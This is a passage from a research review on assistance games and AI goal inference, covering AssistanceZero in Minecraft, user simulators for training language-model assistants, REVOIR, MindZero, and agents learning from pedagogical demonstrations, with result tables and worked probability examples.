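Here h is the history up to that point, Q is the average result of the simulations that have already tried the action, P is the network's initial rating of the action, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula steers the search towards promising actions that it has rarely tried. The search then draws the person's next action from the network's predictions and estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses:

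estimated reward = sum over θ of R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) × P(θ | h′)

The history h′ includes the person's simulated action, so the search takes into account that this action would reveal something about the house. (To reduce noise, Laidlaw and colleagues score the assistant's own blocks with the prediction from just before the person's action.)

The search doesn't have to list whole houses, because the reward adds up cell by cell. For example, if the network gives an empty cell an 80% chance of being stone in the finished house and a 20% chance of staying empty, placing a stone block there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. CLIPS checks every possible goal one by one, which would be infeasible for a task of this size.

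Training then adjusts the network to give higher ratings to the actions that the search favoured, and to predict more accurately the rewards that followed, what the person did, and the true blueprint of the house. The training program has access to the blueprint, although the assistant never sees it while it plays.

The table shows how the assistants did on new houses with a simulated person who imitated real players.

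| Assistant | House completed | Person's blocks placed or broken | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Without memory, the AssistanceZero assistant's contribution fell to about zero. Switching off the search after training made no difference, because the network's first choice of action was already as good as the one the search would have found.

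### One broken block

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' recorded examples, the assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too tall. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then breaks the others.

The break is informative because the person could instead have started on the roof, put in a window or worked on another wall. Someone whose blueprint included that block would almost certainly have done one of these things, because breaking it would lose a point and they would have to replace it later. The break therefore rules out nearly every house with a block in that cell. It is less clear what the break implies about the neighbouring blocks, since the blueprint might just have a gap in that cell.

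This example uses made-up numbers to show how the assistant could decide. The top row has 20 blocks. Before the person breaks one, the assistant gives a 90% chance that the wall is right, an 8% chance that the whole row is surplus, and a 2% chance that there should be a single gap in it. Suppose that a person who sees a mistake corrects it next, starting with any wrong block. The chance that they break this block first is 1 in 20 if the whole row is surplus, because they could start anywhere in it, and also 1 in 20 if there should be one gap, because the gap could belong anywhere in the row. If the wall is right, they don't break anything.

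The two remaining explanations therefore keep their ratio of 8 to 2, so the chance that the whole row is surplus rises from 8% to 80%. Breaking each of the other blocks now gains 0.6 points on average. Before the break, it would have lost about 0.8.

The break only rules out that the wall is right. The assistant favors an extra row over a gap because of the prior it learned from the houses in training. An assistant that had mostly seen level walls could easily misinterpret someone who was building battlements.

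This calculation doesn't require the person to have the assistant in mind. Someone building alone who found a surplus block would also break it and earn a point. A literal robot would draw the same conclusion from the break. The same is true in another example, where the person starts a roof and the assistant continues it while the person works elsewhere.

A third example is closer to pragmatic communication. The person digs the outline of a foundation, and the assistant then helps to dig out the inside. All of those blocks have to be removed anyway, so starting with the outline takes the person little or no extra effort, and it shows the assistant how large the foundation is. But people who dig alone may also start with the outline, just to keep track of the edges, so the person may not be doing it to inform the assistant.

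A better test would be how the assistant interprets the lack of a correction. Suppose it finishes a wall in full view of the person, who carries on with something else. A literal human might correct a mistake at any convenient time, so the lack of a correction is weak evidence that the wall is right. It would be strong evidence from a pedagogic human, who would break a wrong block straight away, before the assistant repeated the mistake on the other walls. A pragmatic assistant should therefore become much more confident than a literal one that the wall is right.

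### Choosing the simulated person

The assistant's human model limits how well it can interpret people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, based partly on recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

Two models are trained without the recordings, using reinforcement learning to maximise reward. One of them, trained with PPO and a bonus for varied behaviour, approximates a Boltzmann-rational person. Three models imitate the recordings. Three more use piKL, which runs a tree search for reward but starts from the actions that an imitation network predicts. The imitation and piKL models in the table learned from all 18 sessions. Prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actions people took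 when building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The gap between 12.23 and 1.89 means that the approximately Boltzmann-rational model assigned a typical human action a probability about 30,000 times lower than the imitation model did. The imitation model predicts people's actions best but builds slowly, apparently because small errors lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. The piKL model predicts people's actions almost as well and builds at about the speed people do.

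Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall. This counts against the Boltzmann rule, which most of the robots in earlier sections used to interpret people. However, all the partners were simulated, and three of the eight were piKL models, so the ranking may overstate piKL's advantage.

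Five people are also a small sample of how people build. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an open-source Minecraft assistant that uses the same set-up but learns from its players' actions as they play. Learning from them could expose it to much more varied building habits.

### Sixteen builders

For the test with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues used an assistant trained with piKL. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. They didn't know which assistant they had.

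The imitation-trained assistant is meant to resemble a language model that first learns to predict text and then to copy good answers. It first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprints removed, and then to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings.

Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Some were impressed that after they had broken one or two incorrect blocks, it would break several others.

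These results are encouraging because the test did not involve the simulated person AssistanceZero had trained with. But the comparison with the imitation assistant is less fair than it looks, because that assistant had only nine sessions with a single helper to copy, while AssistanceZero trained on about eight million steps of play.

### How much of this emerged

The assistant was trained directly to infer the goal, so calling that inference emergent is misleading. After each batch of games, the training program compares the network's predictions of the houses with the blueprints and corrects them cell by cell. With enough practice and a large enough network, the predictions approach the Bayesian posterior, in which the training houses supply the prior and the human model supplies the likelihood. Woodward and colleagues' assistant had to learn goal inference from the reward alone, without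 being shown the correct answers.

These examples probably include many corrections, because an assistant that has just begun training places many wrong blocks, and the simulated person earns a point for breaking each one. The network then learns from the blueprint which neighbouring blocks were also wrong.

The search and the reward led the assistant to return to a wall and break its own blocks after a correction, and to take over a roof so that the person could do something else. No rule prescribed these behaviours, and nobody taught the assistant how to use its predictions, so this part of the claim holds up. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried training PPO to predict the blueprint, but none of those versions built more than 3% of the house. Learning from the correct blueprints in training was therefore not enough without a way to plan with the predictions. Whether planning would work without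 the predictions is untested, because the search needs the predicted house to estimate rewards.

"Understanding pragmatic communication" is a stronger claim, and it depends on whether the simulated person ever acts in order to inform. The search in piKL does not favor informative actions, because it plans as though the other player will do nothing. But the network that imitates people could have learned to act informatively from the nine sessions in which people had a helper.

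People do seem to have acted a little differently when they had a helper. A network trained only on people building alone gave the actions of people with a helper about 9% less probability, on average, than a network trained on the sessions with a helper. Adding the search to the network trained on all the sessions lowered the probability of people's actions by about 9% when they built alone and by 19% when they had a helper. That would make sense if people take a helper into account and the search does not. But dividing up the work would also have this effect, even if people were not trying to inform the helper.

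All three piKL models produced good assistants, including the one based only on people who built alone. Those people had no helper to inform, so an assistant trained with that model could learn only plain goal inference. Its success suggests that plain goal inference is enough for most of the help in this game.

None of the measurements isolates pragmatic understanding. Laidlaw and colleagues counted blocks and asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "The assistant understood my intentions" and "The assistant learned from its mistakes". A literal robot could score well on all of these. A more direct test would train one assistant with a simulated person who acts to inform and another with one who doesn't, then compare their predictions about the house from the same actions by real builders. The current evidence supports the claim that the assistant usefully infers goals,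 but not that its inference is pragmatic.

Even that test would only measure behaviour. Training determines what a network does on its training inputs, and many different programs would do the same things on those inputs. As in the collecting task, one program might infer the goal while another followed a list of habits, such as breaking a whole row whenever someone breaks one block in it. The two could behave identically on ordinary houses but very differently when someone builds battlements.

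This is a serious problem for the hope that assistance games will make powerful AI systems safe, because the safety is supposed to come from the system being uncertain about what people want and continuing to learn from them. Fisac and colleagues knew their robot worked this way because they wrote its equations. But nobody writes the program that a large network learns, and rewarding the network for good assistance doesn't guarantee that it will reason about what people want.

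AssistanceZero lies between the two. Its designers built it to predict the house and plan with that prediction, which anyone can inspect. But the assistant does equally well when the search is off and it takes its actions straight from the network. In that mode, the design doesn't require its actions to depend on the predicted house, although both come from the same layers of the network.

### From blocks to conversation

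Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games can eventually replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a language model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People can be fooled into giving high ratings, and training a model to get a high rating for a single answer does little to encourage it to ask what the user meant. In their proposed assistance game for language models, messages replace blocks and a written task description replaces the blueprint. One language model plays a user who knows the task, and another judges whether the assistant has completed it.

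Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in much this way. The simulated user and the judges know what the user wants, but the assistant sees only the conversation, which lasts up to five exchanges. The researchers varied only the simulated user between training runs. In one run it was a language model instructed to play a user, and in another it was the same model further trained on messages from real users.

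They then asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained original, so the training had made almost no difference. The one trained with the imitator of real users won 58% of its comparisons with the original, and 57% of those with the assistant trained with the role-playing model. A larger imitator was a better training partner, but a larger role-playing model was not.

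Suh and colleagues attribute this to role-playing models being too predictable. They tend to write clear, cooperative messages, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Similarly, the Minecraft assistants that trained with unrealistically efficient builders did worst. An assistant trained on helpful messages may also rely on hints that real users don't give, much as a pragmatic robot mistakenly does with a literal human.

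Unlike AssistanceZero, these assistants never had to predict the hidden goal and learned only from the judges' scores. Their results don't show that reward alone can teach goal inference, because the scores covered the quality of the answers in general. On a separate benchmark, the largest improvements were in neutrality, detail and clarity, which an assistant could improve without getting any better at working out what a user wants.

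Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, argue that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals expressed in ordinary language. In their system, REVOIR, the inference is programmed in instead of learned through training. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates how the user would respond to a question or to an attempt at the task, and chooses the option with the higher net expected value.

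REVOIR treats a correction as information, much as the Minecraft assistant does. As a made-up example, suppose its best guess about what a user wants has a 70% chance of being right. Getting the task right is worth 1 point, asking a question subtracts 0.1, and the answer always reveals what the user wants. If the system gets only one attempt, acting at once is worth 0.7 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so it should ask. Now suppose the user can correct a wrong attempt, which subtracts 0.2. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so it should act first. Building a wall and seeing whether the person breaks any of it can likewise be an easy way to find out how tall it should be.

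In a test with household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct answers, REVOIR often calculated that a question would bring no benefit. Reasoning models without this procedure did not adapt their questions well to the situation, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

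## Agents trained directly to infer a partner's goal

AssistanceZero learned to predict the house because its training program could compare every prediction with the true blueprint. Outside a game, there is usually no such record of the goal. A recording of someone laying a table shows their actions, but not their goal, unless somebody asks them and records the answer. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to infer goals from behaviour without goal labels.

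### A reward without the right answer

The model sees what a person has done so far and writes down several hypotheses about the goal, with a probability q for each. The training program then calculates how well they explain the person's actions:

reward = sum of q × [log P(actions | hypothesis) + log P(hypothesis)] − sum of q × log q

Both sums run over the model's hypotheses. The first uses the likelihood and the prior from Bayes' rule, so the model gets a higher reward for plausible goals under which the person would probably have acted this way. The second, the entropy bonus, rewards the model for spreading its probability over several hypotheses.

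The corridor example shows why the bonus matters. When the woman walks past the kitchen, the correct posterior probability that she is heading to the storeroom is 83%, given equal priors and likelihoods of 0.5 for the storeroom and 0.1 for the alternative.

| Belief in storeroom and post room | Reward | Reward without the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 83% and 17% | −1.20 | −1.66 |
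| 50% and 50% | −1.50 | −2.19 |

The bonus makes the correct posterior score highest. Without it, the model would maximize its score by putting all its probability on one goal. The same holds for any list of distinct hypotheses, and a list that leaves out a likely goal has a lower maximum score. The reward therefore trains the model both in which goals to propose and in how much probability to assign to each.

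For each situation, the model writes 32 sets of hypotheses, and training makes the sets with above-average rewards more likely. After training, it writes one set and no longer needs the program that scored them.

This reward relies on a model of human action and does not use the true goal. In a grid world, Zhang and colleagues use a planner to estimate how likely each action would be under each goal, and treat all goals as equally likely beforehand. In household tasks, a larger language model judges both how likely the actions are under the proposed goal and how plausible that goal is. Without the plausibility judgement, the model being trained could earn a high reward by proposing that the person wanted every object in the kitchen, since almost anything they picked up would fit that goal.

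### Bringing two objects together

The grid world is a 10-by-10 grid with eight objects of different colours and up to 20 obstacles. A simulated person wants to put two particular objects next to each other. They pick up the nearer one and pause between steps as they carry it to the other. They choose moves by the Boltzmann rule and nearly always pick the best one, but in the tests 15% of their actions are random.

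The helper sees every move but doesn't know which of the 28 possible pairs of objects the person wants. At each step, the language model outputs two pairs and a probability for each. A separate planner then scores each of the helper's possible moves under both pairs and weights the scores by those probabilities. The helper generally heads for the object it expects the person to go for second.

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 1,000 episodes and tested them on 20 new ones, with three random seeds. They measured the speedup:

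speedup = steps needed without help / steps needed with help − 1

If the person needs 20 steps alone and 16 with the helper, the speedup is 25%.

| How the helper gets its hypotheses | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | −0.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with MindZero training | 23.0% |
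| Qwen3-VL-8B with MindZero training | 24.5% |

Without MindZero training, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash kept changing their predictions, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up before the task ended. Gemini-3-Flash did have some ability to infer goals. In a separate test with two possible answers to each question about the person's goal, it was right 68% of the time. A helper needs predictions that stay steady as well as being right fairly often.

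The gap in the table probably overstates the benefit of training. The prompt for the trained models stated that the person picks up the nearer object first and required the models to list the objects in that order, while the other models had a looser prompt. The models are also older, and newer ones may be more consistent.

The household tests are a useful check because the untrained models provided some help in them. MindZero training raised the speedup of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 2.3% to 19.1%, but Gemini-3-Flash reached 17.7% without it. When 12 students took the simulated person's place, the trained model gave a speedup of 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash 23.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The training seems to make a small model about as helpful as a much more capable one. It did not work for every model. Llama-3.2-3B, which first needed extra training to write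 hypotheses in the right format, reached only 4.3%.

### When to start helping

A helper that commits after one or two moves may go after the wrong object and have to turn back. If it waits until the person has picked up one object and is walking towards the other, it will probably be right but have little left to do.

In a made-up example, starting immediately on the right object saves the person 10 steps, each step the helper spends watching reduces that saving by one, and starting on the wrong object wastes 8 steps.

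| Steps spent watching | Chance that the best guess is right | Saving if it is right | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 70% | 8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 85% | 6 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 95% | 4 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 99% | 2 | 1.9 |

The helper should start after four steps, when it still has a 15% chance of being wrong. If a mistake wasted only two steps, the helper should start after two.

A helper's mistakes can make a task take longer than it would alone. On one of the students' four household tasks, people needed 47 steps on average alone and 58 with the untrained Qwen3-4B. Overconfidence seems to be a large part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues limited their trained model to its single best guess, its speedup in the simulated household fell from 19.1% to 10.3%, and without the entropy bonus it fell to 5.2%.

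Many assistants wait to help until they are confident of one goal. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that when there are many possible goals, this can take so long that no time remains to act. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) measured the delay with people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm with a fork towards one of three bites of food. An assistant that waited took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold and gave no help for 69% of the time. By then people had already done the hardest part, which was turning the fork to point downwards.

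But the fork has to point downwards whichever bite the person wants. Javdani and colleagues therefore built an assistant that, much like CLIPS, chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. It turned the fork and moved towards all three bites from the start. People finished faster with it and preferred it to the assistant that waited, although they felt less in control. When the task was the easier one of picking up objects from a table, people were again faster with it but tended to prefer the assistant that waited. One participant said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

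MindZero's household tests use the planner from *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which also looks for help that suits several goals. It multiplies the chance that a subgoal is needed by the steps the helper would save, then subtracts the helper's effort and any disturbance to the home. For example, if a person has picked up two forks, they probably need two plates, but it may be unclear which table they are laying. The helper hands them the plates instead of guessing the table. It can also put back a fork that turns out to be unnecessary.

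Some actions serve only one goal, so the designer has to decide how much risk of error to accept. In *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026), a robot picks an object while the speaker is still talking, as soon as the probability of that object passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more early choices, both correct and wrong. The threshold controls the risk of error only if the probabilities are accurate. In simulated tests with unfamiliar words and a threshold of 90%, the robot was right 92% of the time when it committed to an object. When Khan adjusted the robot's confidence using words from its training, that figure fell to 81%.

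A robot can also try to get better evidence sooner by steering the person towards situations where different goals call for different next actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach. Pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter, so watching someone mix reveals little about which they are making. If the robot takes over the shared steps, the person's next action may show which it is. The robot's planner weighs this information against progress on the meal, and it identified goals earlier and more accurately than the methods Ghose and colleagues compared it with.

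### Practising on one's own goals

Four years before MindZero, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, had added goal inference to reinforcement learning in a different way. Their agents are a teacher and a learner, each with a policy, which gives the probability of every action for every goal. To infer the goal of a demonstration, an agent asks how likely it would have been to act that way itself:

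P(goal | demonstration) ∝ P(goal) × product of the agent's own probabilities for each action, given that goal

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues programmed this formula in, but the agents learn the policy that supplies its numbers.

The naive teacher, which this report calls a literal human, learns only to reach each goal. The pedagogical teacher earns an extra point whenever it reaches a goal and can also infer that goal from its own actions. The extra point favours ways of reaching the goal that the teacher would not use for a different goal.

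The learner then watches demonstrations and guesses their goals, and the teacher tells it whether each guess is right. The learner keeps the demonstrations whose goals it guessed correctly and trains on them together with its own attempts. A literal learner does only this, while a pragmatic learner also earns an extra point when it can infer the goal of its own successful attempt.

The main experiment uses simulated robot arms and three coloured blocks, with 35 goals such as stacks and pyramids. Suppose red and green start close together, with blue further away. The naive teacher moves blue next to red whether the goal is to put only those two together or all three. The pedagogical teacher moves red to blue when the goal is only those two, and moves blue to the other two when the goal is all three. In 500 test situations like this, the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of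 the time and the pedagogical teacher's 9%.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained all four pairings with different numbers of demonstrations per goal.

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations | Goals reached, 100 demonstrations | Goals inferred, 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 75% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 76% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 63% | 80% |
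| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 85% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the product of the first two columns is 0.15 for the naive and literal pair and 0.62 for the pedagogical and pragmatic pair. "Few" is relative here, since 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals is 3,500 in total. With 1,000 per goal, every learner reached at least 93% of the goals and the differences were much smaller. With ten per goal, no pair mastered the task.

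The programmed formula also helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a separate neural network trained to identify the goal of each of the pedagogical teacher's demonstrations was right 46% of the time, compared with 69% for the formula. With 1,000 per goal, the network was right 82% of the time and the formula 85%.

### Does either expect to be taught?

The two approaches divide the work between designer and training quite differently.

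| | Block-stacking agents | MindZero |
|---|---|---|
| How likely an action is under each goal | The agent's own learned policy | A planner or a larger language model that the designers chose |
| Possible goals | 35 arrangements of blocks | Pairs of objects, or objects and places for household tasks |
| Feedback on the inference | The teacher confirms or rejects each guess | A score for explaining the actions, without the true goal |
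| What the agent learns | How to act for each goal, which also changes how it interprets others | Which goals to propose and how probable each one is |

The simulated person in MindZero's grid world takes the shortest path to their own goal, as a literal human does, so the helper has no reason to treat their actions as deliberately informative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover agents that reason about each other.

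Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that the pragmatic learner has no model of the teacher, so it can't consider why the teacher chose a demonstration. Yet it can reach the same conclusions as a pragmatic robot, because it assumes that others act as it does. In their simpler environment, an agent draws two balls from a bucket. Drawing pink and then orange achieves goal 1, while drawing orange and then pink achieves both goal 1 and goal 2. If the learner uses either order equally often for goal 1, then when it sees orange and then pink, it gives goal 2 a probability of two-thirds, just as the literal colleague did for the post room. If practice has taught it to always draw pink first for goal 1, as a pedagogic human would, the same demonstration makes it certain of goal 2.

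Pragmatic inference can't be the main reason for the gains with 100 demonstrations, because the pragmatic learner improved even more with the naive teacher than with the pedagogical one. More likely, the extra reward quickly trained it to act differently for different goals, which it must do before it can use its own policy to infer someone else's goal. Mistaking a naive teacher's goal also does little harm, since the teacher corrects the learner, which loses only a demonstration. With 1,000 demonstrations, the pattern looks more like pragmatic inference, because practice raised the accuracy of the learner's inferences by 4.7 points with the pedagogical teacher and 0.7 with the naive one. But the difference is small and comes from five training runs per pairing.

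MindZero's reward formula could train pragmatic inference unchanged. If the planner that scores the actions simulated a pedagogic human, the model would get the highest reward by inferring what a pragmatic robot would infer. The designers would supply the assumption that the person is trying to inform the helper, and the model would learn to apply it.
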